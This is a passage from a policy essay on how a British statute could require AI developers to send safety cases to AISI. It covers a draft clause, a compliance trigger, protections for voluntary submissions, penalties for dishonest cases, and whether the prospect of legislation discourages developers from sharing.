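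The statute itself needs to protect earlier submissions, because a memorandum cannot bind Parliament. It also needs to address confidentiality, because a rule like the FAA's, which covers only voluntary submissions, would not protect documents that developers had to send. A British statute could forbid officials from disclosing safety cases, which would exempt the safety cases from freedom of information requests.

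A clause for a British bill might read:

> From 1 January 2029, a developer must send AISI a safety case for every covered model at least 30 days before release. The duty starts earlier, on six months' notice, if developers release more than 10% of covered models in a calendar year without a timely safety case. A safety case that a developer submitted voluntarily keeps the protections it had when AISI received it. No regulator may use it as evidence of a breach of this Act unless the developer knowingly made a false statement in it.

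Suppose developers release 24 covered models in 2027. Two late or missing safety cases would be 8% of the total, so the legal duty would start in 2029 as planned. Three would be 12.5%, so it would instead start six months after AISI gave notice. The count includes companies that never joined the voluntary scheme, so a company cannot avoid the trigger by refusing to sign.

The trigger lets a few careless developers bring the duty forward for everyone. Ministers could instead have the power to order a named developer to submit after it misses a deadline. This is fairer to the others and needs fewer reviewers, but the developer could accuse ministers of singling it out. A fixed date is worth having in either case, because an official who depends on companies' goodwill may be slow to report that those companies have broken their commitments.

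Voluntary participation should count towards compliance. Developers that took part could update their existing safety cases in the first year instead of writing new ones. The European Code is one precedent, and New York's office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. But submitting a safety case should satisfy only the duty to submit one. If it also counted as proof that the model was safe, developers would gain legal protection from a document that nobody may have read carefully.

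To keep developers candid, the statute should penalise a missing or dishonest safety case much more heavily than one that reveals weaknesses. California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. AISI should also remain the reviewer while another body imposes fines, so that developers can discuss weaknesses with a reviewer that cannot fine them.

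### Whether the prospect of a law discourages sharing

One objection to adding legal duties is that talk of legislation makes developers stop volunteering safety cases. Their lawyers may expect officials to use documents submitted now in later enforcement. A company may also fear that whatever it does voluntarily will become the legal minimum, and decide to do less.

Others claim that developers share safety cases only because they fear legislation. On this view, a government that promised not to legislate would soon stop receiving them.

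A bill can have both effects at once, as the earlier model shows. Developer A had reasons to submit totalling 3 units and reasons not to totalling 2.25. Suppose a bill adds 1 to the reasons to submit, because A wants to show that voluntary submission works, and 2 to the reasons not to, because a regulator might later use the document against it. The totals become 4 for and 4.25 against, so A stops submitting. If the bill protects earlier submissions, the extra 2 disappears and A submits, with 4 for and 2.25 against. D, which had 4 against, goes from unwilling to undecided. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a bill's terms matter more than its existence.

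The evidence from 2026 does not fully support either claim. California's law took effect in January, and Anthropic then published long risk reports in February and August and let METR work inside the company for eleven weeks. The law required only published documents and summaries, so a modest legal duty evidently did not stop Anthropic from volunteering more. But Anthropic is only one company, and it was already unusually open.

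*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September, while the Senate was discussing bills, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to slow development and companies signed the White House accord. The timing suggests that the threat of legislation encouraged these promises, but the alarming incidents that companies were disclosing that month could explain them equally well. In either case, officials do not receive safety cases under the accord.

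AISI had early access to new models for almost three years while no British bill was close to passing. Fear of a British law therefore can't be the main reason companies cooperated, although they may have wanted practice for the European rules.

A government running a voluntary scheme could use its own files to test whether the prospect of legal duties makes developers less candid. AISI could count how many weaknesses each developer admits and how much it withholds, before and after ministers announce a bill. If a developer became noticeably less candid in its next few safety cases, ministers would have time to strengthen the protections before Parliament voted.
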